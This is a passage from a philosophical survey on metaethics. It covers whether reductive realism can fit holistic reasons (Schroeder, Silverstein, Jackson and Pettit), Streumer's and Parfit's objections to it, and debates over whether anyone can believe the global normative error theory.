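If we look for a matching descriptive property and mention only the loan, the property will also belong to acts of returning the book to a Tom who stole it, so it won't even be coextensive. If we say "she borrowed it and Tom owns it", the property will fit the right cases, but Tom's ownership will then be part of the ground. Bader concludes that there may be no descriptive property with the same structure. Some descriptive properties have conditional grounds, so reductive realists could try to find a match, but they would have to do so case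 by case.

This is the disagreement between holists and atomists in another form. An atomist thinks that Tom's ownership was part of Maya's reason, and will say that the descriptive property with both facts in its ground has the right structure. So this argument can persuade only someone who already accepts that enablers differ from reasons. Bader's distinction between normative and metaphysical grounding does not require holism.

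Jackson also worries that distinct normative properties would be idle. If an act would kill many people and save no one, that seems enough to condemn it, and it would be odd to say that some extra property is what really matters. Bader replies that killing many people matters morally only because it makes the act wrong. The moral principles make this feature count, rather than the colour of the killer's coat. He adds that a descriptive account can list every fact on which a verdict depends without distinguishing the reasons from mere conditions. Jackson could answer that the deaths matter because of what they are, and that calling the act wrong reports this without explaining it.

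Bader's account also leaves part of the demand for an explanation unmet. Rightness and being D* have the same grounds, but they go together in every possible world only if the same moral principles hold in every world. If the principles varied between worlds, as they might if they were like laws of nature, "is right" and "is D*" would not be necessarily coextensive, so (N) would not apply. It would not follow that a genocide might have been wonderful, since there may be limits on what the principles could be. But Bader thinks that in that case we could not know which principles hold in our own world. We learn causal laws by observing patterns of causes and effects, but we cannot similarly observe which acts are right. Reasoning alone could tell us only which principles are possible.

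He therefore thinks that the most plausible forms of realism have the same principles in every world. He admits that this doubt about our knowledge gives us a reason to believe that the principles do not vary but does not explain why they don't. Realists still have to explain this, ideally by finding a source of moral principles that is the same in every world. Ridge asked how rightness could be distinct from everything descriptive and yet never vary on its own. That question has become one about why these principles could not have been different. Reductive realists do not face it in this form, because on their view rightness is one of the descriptive properties and so cannot vary independently of them.

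## Whether a descriptive property can fit holistic reasons

Reductive realists accept step 4 but still think that rightness exists, so they have to explain how a descriptive property could fit reasons that change valence with context. Holism may seem to make this impossible, because it implies that we can't say what it is to be a reason by listing features such as pleasure and promises.

A reductive realist doesn't need that list. She can try to reduce the relation of being a reason, and leave open which facts stand in it. Water, for example, causes burning paper to go out but causes burning oil to flare up, yet "causes" is a descriptive predicate with the same meaning in both cases. Similarly, one descriptive relation might hold between a fact and an act in one context but not in another. Finding such a relation would solve what McNaughton and Rawling call the pattern problem, but she would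 still have to show that it is the same relation as being a reason, and doesn't merely accompany it.

### Reasons and desires

Schroeder proposes a relation of this kind in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), where he defends the view that desires ultimately explain all reasons for action. His main example concerns two people invited to a party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley dislikes it. As Kadoya, in *Mark Schroeder, Slaves of the Passions*, reports the case, the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley not to go. The analysis, roughly, is this:

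A fact R is a reason for a person to do A if and only if she desires something and R helps explain why her doing A would promote it.

Ronnie wants to dance, and Bradley wants to avoid dancing. The fact that there will be dancing at the party helps explain why going would promote what Ronnie wants and why staying at home would promote what Bradley wants. The fact has opposite valences for the two men, but the same relation between fact, action and desire accounts for both.

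Ronnie's desire is what Dancy calls an enabler, not part of his reason, so Schroeder can accept the holist's claim that the reason is simply that there will be dancing.

A review of *Slaves of the Passions* describes an old difficulty for theories of this kind. If Ronnie's desire gives him a reason because everyone has a reason to serve their desires, then no desire explains that general reason, and the theory is false. Schroeder answers that desires explain reasons because facts about desires are part of what it is to be a reason. Similarly, having three sides explains why a figure is a triangle, without a further rule that three-sided figures ought to be triangles.

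The analysis can also handle the stolen book. Suppose Maya wants borrowed things to get back to their owners. If Tom owns the book, the fact that she borrowed it from him helps explain why taking it to him would promote what she wants. If he stole it, returning it to him would not get it back to its owner, so the loan is no reason to take it to him.

That verdict depends on what Maya wants. If she only wants to please Tom, the loan may still be a reason to take him the book he stole. If returning the book would promote nothing she wants, she has no reason to return it even to its rightful owner, which many people will find hard to believe. A defender of the analysis can reply that almost everyone wants something that depends on other people's trust, and returning what we borrow helps to keep that trust. But if nobody would ever find out that Maya kept the book, this gives her too weak a reason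 to return it.

Dancy rejects what the analysis implies about the man who tortures a cat. The man wants pleasure, and the fact that he would enjoy the torture helps explain why it would promote what he wants. On this analysis, that fact is therefore a reason for him to do it. But a holist who objects to this result is objecting to the role of desires. Her objection doesn't support the claim that descriptive relations can't vary with context, since this one does.

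### Reasons and sound reasoning

Silverstein (2016), in *Reducing Reasons*, follows Jonathan Way in taking a fact to be a reason for a response if and only if it is a premise in sound reasoning that concludes in that response, which may be a belief, an act or an attitude such as admiration. Silverstein argues that soundness is a descriptive property too, although "sound" seems to be a normative word because to reason soundly is to reason well.

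Silverstein starts with reasoning about what to believe. Deductive reasoning is sound if its premises are true and there is no possible world where they are true and the conclusion is false. Inductive reasoning is sound if its premises are true and make the conclusion more likely. Seeing water fall outside your window normally supports the conclusion that it is raining, but not if you know that the sky is clear and that someone is washing the windows above yours. We can describe this difference without normative words, provided that confirmation is not normative, which he admits is controversial.

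To extend the account to action, he borrows an argument from David Velleman. Hunters must be able to describe what they are hunting as something other than "the quarry", or they would have nothing in particular to look for. Similarly, reasoning about what to do must have some aim more specific than working out what to do. Suppose, for illustration, that its aim is pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham may have thought. If I choose a book because Oprah Winfrey recommended it, my reasoning is sound only if her recommendation is evidence that I will enjoy it. Silverstein concludes that to be a reason for an act is to be evidence that the act will best achieve the aim of practical reasoning, whatever that aim is.

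Evidence changes valence easily. In the language of probability, a fact E is evidence for a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K),

and it is evidence against H if the first probability is lower than the second. Suppose Clara and David each enjoy half of the novels they read. Clara has enjoyed eight of the last ten novels that Winfrey recommended, and David has enjoyed one. If these records are a good guide, a new recommendation raises the probability that Clara will enjoy the novel from 0.5 to 0.8, and lowers the probability that David will enjoy it from 0.5 to 0.1. On the illustrative assumption about pleasure, the recommendation is a reason for Clara to choose the novel and a reason for David not to.

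The example of the drug that switches how colours look works in the same way. If something looks red, that normally raises the probability that it is red, but lowers it for someone who knows she has taken the drug. Dancy thinks reasons for belief are the clearest case of holism, so it would be odd for him to say that no descriptive relation could behave like this.

Silverstein also gives an account of weight, on which "the stronger the evidence, the weightier the reason." Suppose I promised to meet you at the airport but could save several lives by breaking my promise. Reasoning from the promise to the decision to meet you is sound on its own, but the further premise that I could save lives defeats it.

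Silverstein's account fits less well with Dancy's division between reasons and enablers. If the loan is evidence about what Maya should do, Tom's ownership of the book presumably is too, so it would also be a reason. Silverstein mentions this problem in a note but says he has no space to answer it. But even if he has to count enablers as reasons, the loan can still be evidence for an act in one context and not in another, which is all holism requires.

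A more serious problem is finding the right aim. If practical reasoning aims at the agent's own pleasure, a cat's screams are a reason for a sadist to keep hurting it, because they are evidence that he will enjoy himself. Velleman thinks the aim is intelligibility: roughly, we try to do what would make sense to us. This aim might not exclude cruelty either, since being cruel might make sense to a cruel man.

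Silverstein also can't avoid the problem by saying that we aim to do what we ought to do. His view would then amount to that of Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star, who hold that a reason for an act is evidence that one ought to do it. An analysis containing "ought" is not reductive, so he has to assume that people can reason about what to do without aiming at what they ought to do under that description.

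To turn Schroeder's or Silverstein's analysis of reasons into an analysis of rightness, we would also need a descriptive account of how reasons combine. If we had one, right acts would share a descriptive pattern involving the agent's desires or the aim of her reasoning as well as features of the act. Step 2 would then be false even though reasons are holistic. But a particularist who thinks that no finite formula describes how reasons combine could accept either analysis and still doubt that anyone will find such a pattern.

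### Jackson's proposal about moral terms

Jackson's reductive proposal starts from moral language as a whole. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in a theory they call folk morality, which consists of what people commonly believe about right and wrong. The theory has three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect non-moral descriptions with moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral terms with one another, such as "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, such as "people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians".

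To turn this theory into a definition, Jackson and Pettit use a method that they trace to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Suppose folk morality contained only three claims: killing is typically wrong, no act is both right and wrong, and people tend to avoid acts they believe to be wrong. We can replace the moral terms with variables:

There are properties P and Q such that acts of killing typically have Q, no act has both P and Q, and people tend to avoid acts they believe to have Q.

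To be wrong is then to have the property that takes the place of Q. For the whole of folk morality, let T(x₁, …, xₙ) be the theory with a variable in place of each moral term, and let xᵢ be the variable that replaces "rightness". Then:

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)].

No moral term appears after "if and only if", so the definition is reductive, but it does not specify which property plays the role of rightness. Moral theorists have to discover that. If utilitarians are correct, that property is maximising happiness.

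Jackson and Pettit's main argument for this account is that it explains how people argue about moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism object that it sometimes permits punishing the innocent, that it forbids doing less than the best even when the best is very demanding, and that nobody could live by it. The first objection concerns input clauses, the second internal role clauses, and the third output clauses. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer every objection of this kind, they would have nothing left to prove.

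A holist can accept much of this. An input clause such as "killing is typically wrong" allows for exceptions, and the property that plays the role of rightness may be extremely complicated. A particularist will be more suspicious, because if no finite set of principles captures the moral truths, then folk morality either has infinitely many clauses or leaves some cases open. If it leaves cases open, several sets of properties may satisfy T. An act might then be right according to the definition because it has a property from one set, and wrong because it has a property from another. To prevent this, Jackson and Pettit need exactly one set of properties to satisfy T.

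Jackson and Pettit think the meanings of moral terms should be fixed by mature folk morality, the theory on which people will converge after careful reflection. They don't appeal to present-day folk morality because parts of it are inconsistent or prejudiced. Whether people will converge is an empirical question. Jackson and Pettit also describe a mature morality as free from attitudes that we "rightly realize need to be jettisoned", and "rightly" looks like a normative word. If they keep it, they are using a normative term to explain what normative terms ascribe. They could instead describe how people would in fact reflect, but those people might converge on something terrible.

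### What makes a predicate ascribe one property

Streumer's case against reductive realism generalises this problem. In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer argues that normative judgements are true or false, that non-reductive realism is false, and that reductive realism is false as well. Against reductive realism, he asks what makes it the case that a normative predicate ascribes one particular descriptive property and not another. Tiefensee (2019), in *What's Wrong with Relaxing?*, reconstructs his argument, which for "is right" runs as follows:

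1. If reductive realism is true, "is right" ascribes some descriptive property D.
2. If "is right" ascribes D, something must explain why it does, and the explanation must be compatible with reductive realism.
3. There is no such explanation.
4. So "is right" does not ascribe a descriptive property.

Streumer supports the third premise by considering three possible explanations and rejecting each of them.

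| What makes "is right" ascribe D | Example | Streumer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Its users would apply it to things that have D, in conditions that we can specify descriptively. | They know all the non-normative facts and have consistent beliefs. | False guarantee |
| Its users would apply it to things that have D, in conditions that we specify normatively. | They have reflected as rationally as possible. | Regress |
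| The correct moral theory applies it to things that have D. | Utilitarianism is correct, and D is maximising happiness. | Circularity |

If descriptive conditions fix what "is right" ascribes, nobody who meets those conditions can be mistaken about which acts are right. Streumer thinks someone who meets them could still be mistaken. We can imagine a well-informed and consistent man who calls it right to torture cats for fun, and these qualities do not seem to make him correct.

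We could exclude this man by requiring that people reflect rationally. But "rational" is a normative predicate, so we must ask what makes it ascribe the property it does. If the answer is that people would apply it to certain things after reflecting rationally, the same question arises again.

The appeal to the correct moral theory raises the question of what makes a theory correct. A non-reductive realist can say that utilitarianism is correct if the acts that are right according to it are in fact right. According to Streumer, a reductive realist can't say this, because on the reductive view being right consists in having the descriptive property that "is right" ascribes. To find out which theory is correct, we would already need to know which property that is.

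Schroeder, in his review of the book, objects that these three explanations don't come close to covering all the possibilities. Two of them concern what people would say in certain conditions. Most serious theories of meaning instead appeal to how things actually are, such as linguistic conventions, the causes of our use of a word, or the inferences we draw with it. A general reason to prefer such theories is that if we knew everything, we might also have given "right" a different meaning, so what we would then call right may be no evidence of what the word means now.

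The appeal to the correct moral theory could fill the gap only if it covered all these other theories, and Schroeder doubts that it is a theory of meaning at all. The correct moral theory is true whatever words anyone uses, so it would be the same even if the Albanian expression for "wrong" meant something else. The theory therefore can't by itself explain what the expression means. If we say instead that the theory as stated in Albanian explains the meaning, we assume that Albanian words already have their meanings.

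Schroeder also thinks the regress objection fails. Suppose "right" ascribes rightness partly because we would apply the word to right acts after rational reflection. Then what "returning the book is right" means depends on how we would use the word "right". It does not follow that the rightness of returning the book depends on how we would use the word. If English speakers had used "right" to mean "left-handed", the sentence would have been false, but returning the book would still have been right. Speakers' rational reflection can also help fix what they mean even if they don't think about rationality or have a word for it. A regress would arise only if speakers used "right" as shorthand for a description containing "rational", and "rational" as shorthand for another such description.

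He applies Streumer's reasoning to the word "use" to show that something has gone wrong. Something must make it the case that "use" ascribes the relation it does. If the explanation is how people would use the word in certain descriptive conditions, people in those conditions can't be mistaken about what counts as use. If it is how they would use the word in certain conditions of use, there is a regress. But nobody concludes that "use" ascribes no relation.

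This comparison is effective against the regress. It does less to remove the worry about the man who approves of torturing cats, because our intuition that he is mistaken is much stronger than any intuition that someone's judgements about use are mistaken. Tiefensee says it is hard to see how the guarantee could be false. If a word means "right", it is true of exactly the right acts. That is correct, but Streumer's guarantee concerns whether people in certain conditions could misapply the word, and people can often misapply a word that is true of exactly the right acts.

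A reductive realist has a better reply. If her view is true, reflecting rationally is itself some descriptive way of reflecting. People who reflect in that way then apply "right" correctly, though we may be unable to recognise it as rational reflection when it is specified in descriptive terms. The guarantee could seem false to us for the same reason that someone who knew no chemistry might doubt that a glass of H2O must contain water. The realist would still have to explain what makes "rational" ascribe this way of reflecting, and she might find an explanation among the theories of meaning Schroeder lists.

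Tiefensee replies to Streumer on behalf of relaxed realists, who believe that normative truths exist but need no metaphysical support. Their main response is to reject (N), but she argues that they could accept that normative properties are descriptive and still answer Streumer. Two words can ascribe the same property even if we can't explain the meaning of one in terms of the other. So a relaxed realist can hold that rightness is a descriptive property and also use normative words to say what fixes the meaning of "right".

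Tiefensee also rejects the charge of circularity. Streumer seems to assume that we must determine which property "right" ascribes before we ask which moral sentences are true. On a view associated with Donald Davidson, we instead interpret a whole language together, treating many of its sentences as true, and assign properties to its predicates so that those sentences come out true. Moral theories can then help to determine what "right" ascribes. But she admits that relaxed realists have not yet worked out their own theory of meaning, so she has shown only that Streumer hasn't ruled out such a theory.

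Schroeder compares Streumer's argument with Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons. In it, the inhabitants of another planet use a word like our "right" to guide their actions, but a different descriptive property explains when they apply it. If we say an act is right and they say it is not, we seem to disagree. But a theory on which the two words ascribe different properties implies that we are talking about different things. This is a problem for Jackson and Pettit if mature folk morality on the other planet would differ from ours.

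Horgan and Timmons believe that every reductive theory has counterexamples of this kind. Schroeder replies that because they know how to construct the examples, they must know which features of a case lead us to think that two communities mean the same thing. A reductive realist could build her theory of meaning on those features, such as a word's role in guiding action. She would then have to explain how such a role picks out one descriptive property when two communities guide their actions so differently.

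As it stands, Streumer's argument counts only against a few theories of how normative predicates come to ascribe the properties they do. Schroeder adds that if we have good reason to think rightness is a particular property, and a theory of meaning can't explain why "right" ascribes it, we may have reason to reject the theory.

### Parfit's normativity objection

Derek Parfit thought that reductive realism was conceptually impossible. Anyone who understands the words can see, without investigating rivers or heat, that a river could not be a sonnet and that heat could not have turned out to be a shade of blue. Parfit claimed that we can see in the same way that no normative property could be a natural one. He called this argument the normativity objection, and Bedke (2020) examines it in *What Normativity Cannot Be*. The objection does not rely on holism, so it applies to a utilitarian with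 one simple principle as much as to Jackson.

The usual reply is that concepts can fail to reveal an identity without ruling it out. Someone can understand the words "water" and "H2O" without being able to tell whether water is H2O. Even if our concepts exclude some identities, such as that justice is the number four, it doesn't follow that they exclude the identity of rightness with a natural property that all and only right acts have. In *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought*, Laskowski (2015) discusses the kind of reductive realism that relies on this reply, which he calls non-analytical naturalism.

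Schroeder (2005), in *Realism and Reduction*, looks for a deeper reason why philosophers like Parfit find reduction hopeless. He imagines someone who claims to believe in the Christian God because she thinks God is the strong nuclear force, which holds the nuclei of atoms together. We would call her an atheist, because too much of what Christians believe about God is false of the strong nuclear force. It did not create the universe and doesn't know anything. She could give "create" a new meaning to make "God created the universe" true, but then she would have to revise what we believe about creating in general, including building models out of matchsticks.

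Schroeder thinks the normative is different, because most of our central beliefs about it connect normative notions with one another. For example, philosophers who see a connection between judging that you ought to do something and being motivated to do it usually say that it holds if you are practically rational. Hardly anyone now believes that it always holds. Someone who reduces "ought" can therefore adjust her account of rationality to match, without changing what we believe about anything non-normative. If Schroeder is right, the comparison with God doesn't show that reduction must change the subject. Every actual proposal might still do so, and we would have to look at them one by one to find out.

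Nathan Howard and Laskowski have tried to strengthen Parfit's objection. As Bedke reports it, their argument poses a dilemma for reductive realists. If the meaning of "rightness" is just the property it refers to, it is hard to explain how we know without investigation that rightness is not a yellow rose. If the word also carries a description, such as "what a fully informed observer would want people to do", reductive realists can explain this knowledge, but they face a problem about basic moral principles.

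Suppose the principle of utility is such a principle. Its truth doesn't depend on today being Monday or on our being in Chicago, and we seem to know this just from understanding the principle. Howard and Laskowski suggest that its truth doesn't depend on any other fact about the world either. They use the philosopher Kit Fine's term "unworldly" for truths that hold regardless of how things are in any possible world, as truths of arithmetic seem to.

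Bedke gives two main replies. First, basic principles might merely summarise facts about particular acts, and natural facts might make those acts right or wrong. Second, even if no natural fact makes a principle true, the properties it mentions might still be identical. For example, it seems true regardless of how things are in any world that something is luminous if and only if it radiates light, but being luminous can still be the same property as radiating light.

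Bedke then offers what he considers the best version of the objection:

1. Normative concepts present the properties they ascribe as having a nature that we can describe only in normative terms, for example as guiding us with authority.
2. Natural properties do not have a nature of this kind.
3. So normative concepts exclude any identity between normative and natural properties.

The first premise has to mean that normative concepts reveal what normative properties are like, not just that they give our thoughts a special character. Some philosophers similarly say that we know what pain is by feeling it. But pain is a state of mind and wrongness is a property of acts, so it is less plausible that thinking about wrongness could reveal its nature. Elizabeth Anscombe examined her own sense of "ought" and concluded that it was left over from an abandoned way of thinking. Horgan and Timmons report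 that introspection doesn't tell them whether moral experience is about properties in the world at all.

Parfit admitted that he could not helpfully explain what he meant by "reason" in other terms. In *Irreducibly Normative Properties*, Heathwood tries to say more on behalf of non-reductive realists. He proposes that anyone who ascribes a normative property to something necessarily commends or condemns it, because of the property's nature. A person who sincerely says that Martin is a good man thereby commends him, even if she feels nothing.

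If Heathwood is right, goodness can't be a property such as giving people pleasure, because someone can say that Martin gives people pleasure without commending him. A reductive realist will answer that we commend Martin by using the word "good", and that we attribute the same property to him whichever words we use. So Heathwood's proposal, like Bedke's first premise, needs an argument that what is special about normative judgements comes from the properties and not from our ways of thinking about them.

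Bedke is not convinced that his first premise is true, but he thinks there may be an argument for it. Normative thoughts seem to give us authoritative guidance, and a non-reductive realist can explain this by saying that the thoughts reveal properties that really have such authority. Reductive realists often say instead that we project our attitudes onto the world. Bedke replies that projection is a metaphor, and that they need to explain how an attitude could give a concept this appearance of authority.

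## The error theory that remains, and whether anyone can believe it

If neither kind of realist has a good answer, rightness would have to be descriptive to exist, but could not be descriptive. Stratton-Lake compares this result to Kant's antinomies, pairs of opposed claims that each have an apparently compelling proof. Streumer defends the proofs of both claims about rightness. Together they imply that there are no normative properties and could not have been any, just as there could not have been a round square.

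The error theory that Streumer defends applies to all normative judgements, not just moral ones. A list like D* can also be given for reasons for belief, which holists think change valence as readily as reasons for action, and Streumer's case against reductive realism applies to every normative predicate. The theory therefore counts even instrumental judgements as false, such as the judgement that someone who wants to catch a train ought to leave now.

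Stratton-Lake notes that the theory makes only simple, positive normative judgements false. "If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C" is true on this theory, because nothing is better than anything else. "Torture is not wrong" is also true if it only denies that torture has the property of being wrong. But the theory doesn't imply that torture is permissible, since permissibility would be another normative property.

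Non-cognitivists can deny that there are normative properties and still condemn torture, so Streumer has to reject their view too. His reason is that when two people make conflicting normative judgements, at most one of the judgements is correct. We should expect this if the judgements are beliefs, but not if they are attitudes like a taste for olives. A non-cognitivist can answer that "at most one is correct" expresses a further attitude, disapproval of one person approving of something while another disapproves of it. Streumer imagines a community that dislikes conflicting tastes and says that at most one of them is correct. He thinks something would be missing from the way these people endorse that claim. This is thin evidence, because he doesn't say what is missing, and their claim may sound odd to us only because we never call tastes correct.

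### Streumer's argument that nobody can believe it

Streumer also argues that nobody can believe the global error theory, himself included. Hyun and Sampson (2014), in *On Believing the Error Theory*, set out his argument as follows:

1. Anyone who believes the error theory thinks that, if it is true, nothing is a reason to believe it.
2. If we think that something follows from our beliefs, we believe that thing too.
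3. So anyone who believes the error theory thinks that nothing is a reason to believe it.
4. Nobody can believe something while thinking that there is no reason to believe it.
5. So the error theory is something that nobody can believe.

"Believe" here means "fully believe", or be wholly confident. The argument allows that someone might be fairly confident that the theory is true.

The first premise relies on the error theory's claim that there are no normative properties. Being a reason for a belief is a normative property, so if the theory is true, nothing is a reason to believe anything, including the theory itself. Streumer assumes that anyone who understands the theory well enough to believe it will see this.

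To support the second premise, Streumer imagines someone who says she believes that all human beings are mortal and that Socrates was a human being. She says she sees what follows, but claims not to believe that Socrates was mortal. Streumer thinks she must be insincere, or not understand what she is saying, or be considering whether to give up one of these beliefs. In each case, she does not fully believe everything she claims to believe.

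He defends the fourth premise in the same way, using the example of someone who says, "Socrates was mortal, but there is no reason to believe that Socrates was mortal." He makes an exception for compulsive and deluded beliefs. A man might admit that he has no reason to think his neighbours are spying on him and still be unable to stop thinking it. But people who came to believe the error theory would do so because of philosophical arguments, so the exception would not cover them.

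The error theory could be true even if nobody can believe it, so the argument does not show that it is false. Similarly, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true of someone asleep in a windowless room, though she could not sensibly believe it.

He says we can still come close to believing the error theory. We can believe different parts of it at different times. For example, we can believe one day that normative judgements ascribe properties, and another day that there are no such properties. We can also believe that there are sound arguments that together seem to show that the theory is true.

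### Why he counts this in the theory's favour

One objection to the error theory is that its opponents needn't worry about it, since they make no rational mistake in rejecting a theory there is no reason to believe. Streumer agrees that there is no reason to believe it. As Chevarie-Cossette (2019) reports, he points out that the theory's content shows only that there is no reason to believe it if it is true, which can persuade only someone who already believes it. He relies instead on the claim that there can't be a reason for people to believe what they are unable to believe. But we can come close to believing the theory, so there can be reasons for us to do that, and it can be a mistake not to.

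Another objection is that the theory threatens our deepest moral convictions. Streumer answers that a theory nobody can believe can't undermine anyone's convictions. Hyun and Sampson argue that this answer conflicts with the previous one. We can come close to believing the global theory by believing the part of it that concerns morality. If we have reason to come close, we seem to have reason to give up our moral convictions. If we don't, opponents of the theory needn't worry about it.

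The most common objection to the error theory is that it is much less plausible than the claim that we ought not to torture children for fun. Streumer agrees, but he explains this by our inability to believe the error theory. A theory we can't believe will seem implausible to us whether or not it is true, so the fact that it seems implausible is not a sign that it is false.

He concludes that our inability to believe the theory makes it more likely to be true. This means that something we had counted as evidence against the theory no longer counts, so the theory is more likely to be true than we thought. Being unbelievable can't itself be evidence of truth, since false theories can be unbelievable too.

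In his review of Streumer's book, Koons doubts that Streumer can say what the book is for. Streumer compares himself to Socrates, who aimed at truth rather than persuasion. But thinking that a theory is true means believing it, so Streumer, who holds that no one can believe the error theory, can't regard himself as defending an important truth. Koons suggests reading him instead as an ancient sceptic, whose arguments lead people to suspend judgement.

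### Whether belief requires a reason

Most critics who think we can believe the theory reject the fourth premise. Möller and Lillehammer, in *We Can Believe the Error Theory*, describe a religious man, Soren, who thinks God's existence is incompatible with natural science and concludes that there is no reason to believe in God. He has complete faith in God anyway. They also describe a student reading Hume who is convinced that there is no reason to believe the sun will rise tomorrow, but who finds when he leaves his study that he is entirely confident it will.

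Streumer can answer the second example more easily than the first. The student may hold the two beliefs at different times, and perhaps he can't help expecting the sun to rise, so that the exception for compulsive beliefs applies. The same may be true of the examples that Hyun and Sampson take from Thomas Reid, such as the belief that one's senses are reliable. But Soren's faith need not be compulsive, and he holds both beliefs at once. He may be irrational, but if the fourth premise is true, his state of mind is impossible.

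Möller and Lillehammer suggest weakening the premise to say that we can't rationally have a belief while believing there is no reason for it. By "rationally" they mean only that a person's attitudes are consistent and coherent, which they don't consider normative. They then argue that even the weaker premise fails, because "reason" is ambiguous. If a reason for a belief is just evidence for it, the premise is plausible, but an error theorist can think there is plenty of evidence for her theory. If a reason must also have the normative property of counting in favour of a belief, she will say that there are no such reasons and that evidence is all she needs.

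The sentence "Socrates was mortal, but there is no reason to believe it" supports them. It sounds confused because we take it to mean that there is no evidence. Suppose someone says instead, "The evidence makes it practically certain that Socrates was mortal, but it doesn't have the further property of counting in favour of believing this." She sounds like a philosopher with an unusual theory, and it is hard to deny that she believes Socrates was mortal.

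Streumer replies that we can't base a belief on evidence without at least implicitly judging that the evidence counts in favour of the belief. Without that judgement, he thinks, we would see the evidence as merely causing the belief. Möller and Lillehammer doubt that these are the only options. They add that even if he is right, someone could still be fully confident of the theory, though not fully rational. Streumer's argument began with a remark that almost everyone finds confused, but it now depends on a theory of what it is to base a belief on evidence, which an error theorist has no obvious reason to accept.

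Critics have challenged the other premises too, with less success. Hyun and Sampson object to the first premise that people often miss what their beliefs obviously entail. For example, someone may believe that there are no animals in the room without thinking about falcons. But Streumer could restrict his argument to people who have noticed that the error theory leaves no reason to believe it, and they are the people whose beliefs are in dispute. Against the second premise, *Belief and the Error Theory* (Forcehimes and Talisse 2016) mentions a demon who lets someone believe an argument's premises and see that they entail its conclusion, but prevents her from believing the conclusion. This may show that Streumer's premise is not a necessary truth, but it doesn't show that ordinary people can fail to believe what they see their beliefs entail.

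Hyun and Sampson also imagine a world where schools teach children the error theory from an early age, nobody has heard of any alternative, and people gather on Sundays to sing hymns about J. L. Mackie. They think it more likely that someone in this world fully believes the theory than that all of Streumer's premises are true. Streumer can reply that people can sing hymns about a theory without understanding it. The example is persuasive only if we can imagine someone in this congregation who knows that the theory leaves her no reason to believe it and is still wholly confident of it, which is what the fourth premise denies.

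### Harrison's use of holism

Someone who reaches the error theory through the combined argument has a particular reason to doubt the fourth premise, because she begins as a holist. In *Believable Normative Error Theory*, Harrison (2021) argues that a holist will not think the truth of a proposition always generates a normative reason to believe it. He describes five scenarios in which it is believable that a truth generates no such reason, and uses each to construct a counterexample to the claim that we can't believe a proposition while believing there is no reason to believe it.

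The following case illustrates the strategy. Maya sees seven rows of six coins and works out that there are 42. She also thinks that evidence gives people reasons for belief only about matters worth having a view on, and that the number of coins is not one of them. She therefore believes both that there are 42 coins and that there is no reason to believe it. On her view, the triviality of the question disables a reason that the same evidence would have given her if she had been counting the coins to pay a debt.

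The fourth premise is about which beliefs people can hold together, so Maya's opinion about reasons need not be correct. Many philosophers will say that it isn't, and that what she sees is a reason to believe that there are 42 coins, however little it matters how many there are. Streumer would have to say that she doesn't hold this opinion, perhaps because she means only that having the belief wouldn't be useful. That may be true of some people who talk like Maya, but it is less plausible of a holist who has distinguished useful beliefs from well-supported ones and still says that in this case the evidence gives her no reason.

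Even if this example succeeds, Maya still thinks that evidence gives people reasons in most other cases, whereas an error theorist thinks that nothing is ever a reason for any belief. Examples like hers therefore do not refute the narrower premise that nobody can have a belief while believing that there are no reasons for any belief, and Streumer could retreat to that premise.

But these local examples do weaken the case for it. Streumer's evidence for the original premise was also a local example, the sentence about Socrates. If people can sometimes believe what they think they have no reason to believe, he needs a new argument that they can't do so for all their beliefs at once, and it is not obvious what that argument would be. Maya is confident about the coins because she counted them, not because she thinks evidence gives her reasons on other subjects. It is hard to see why giving up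 that general belief would have to make her less sure that seven sixes are 42.

So local examples remove the main support for saying that nobody can believe the global theory, though they do not directly show that anyone can. Harrison similarly concludes only that nobody has yet shown the theory to be unbelievable.

### Bruno's argument from the moral error theory

Bruno (2020), in *Error Theory, Unbelievability, and the Normative Objection*, grants for the sake of argument that nobody can believe the global theory, but argues that this doesn't protect the arguments for it. The moral error theory, which Mackie defended, is only the claim that there are no moral properties. It doesn't deny that there are reasons for belief, so Streumer accepts that we can believe it.

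Streumer argues that all normative properties would have to be descriptive and would also have to be not descriptive. Moral properties are normative properties, so if this argument is sound, the same argument restricted to moral properties is sound too. In a simplified form, Bruno's objection is this:

1. If the argument for the global error theory is sound, a parallel argument for the moral error theory is sound.
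2. If a claim conflicts with a theory and is much more plausible than it, we should reject the theory, unless the theory is unbelievable.
3. The claim that we ought not to torture children for fun conflicts with the moral error theory and is much more plausible.
4. We can believe the moral error theory.
5. So we should reject the moral error theory, and the parallel argument for it is not sound.
6. So the argument for the global error theory is not sound.

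An error theorist might object that this argument relies on a judgement about what we "should" reject, since on her view every such judgement is false. But we can restate the argument without "should". If the parallel argument is sound, the moral error theory is true. So if the plausibility of the claim about torture is good evidence that the moral error theory is false, it is equally good evidence that the parallel argument, and therefore the original one, contains a mistake.

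Streumer has said that his arguments will make us believe a moral error theory only if we mistakenly think that they don't apply to reasons for belief. Someone who sees that they do apply can't believe their conclusion. Bruno accepts that this may be true of Streumer and of people he has convinced. But other people can consider whether moral properties would have to be both descriptive and not descriptive without having any view about reasons for belief. Such a person can believe the premises and the conclusion, but she will still find the conclusion far less plausible than the claim about torture. This can't be because some other theory is unbelievable, if she has never considered that theory.

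This objection applies even more directly to the combined argument. Its fifth step is only that there is no property of rightness, which moral error theorists believe. A defender of that argument therefore can't say that we resist the conclusion because we are unable to accept it. As Bruno acknowledges, however, the objection implies only that there is a mistake, without identifying it.

### Whether we are surer of morality than of (N)

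Stratton-Lake goes further and names the premise he would give up, which is (N). He asks us to suppose that Streumer's argument is compelling if (N) is true. We can then either accept (N) and stop believing that rape is wrong, or keep that belief and reject (N). He thinks it is more sensible to reject (N). Philosophers call this kind of reply Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who said he was more certain of ordinary facts, such as that he had hands, than of the premises sceptics used to argue that he could not know them.

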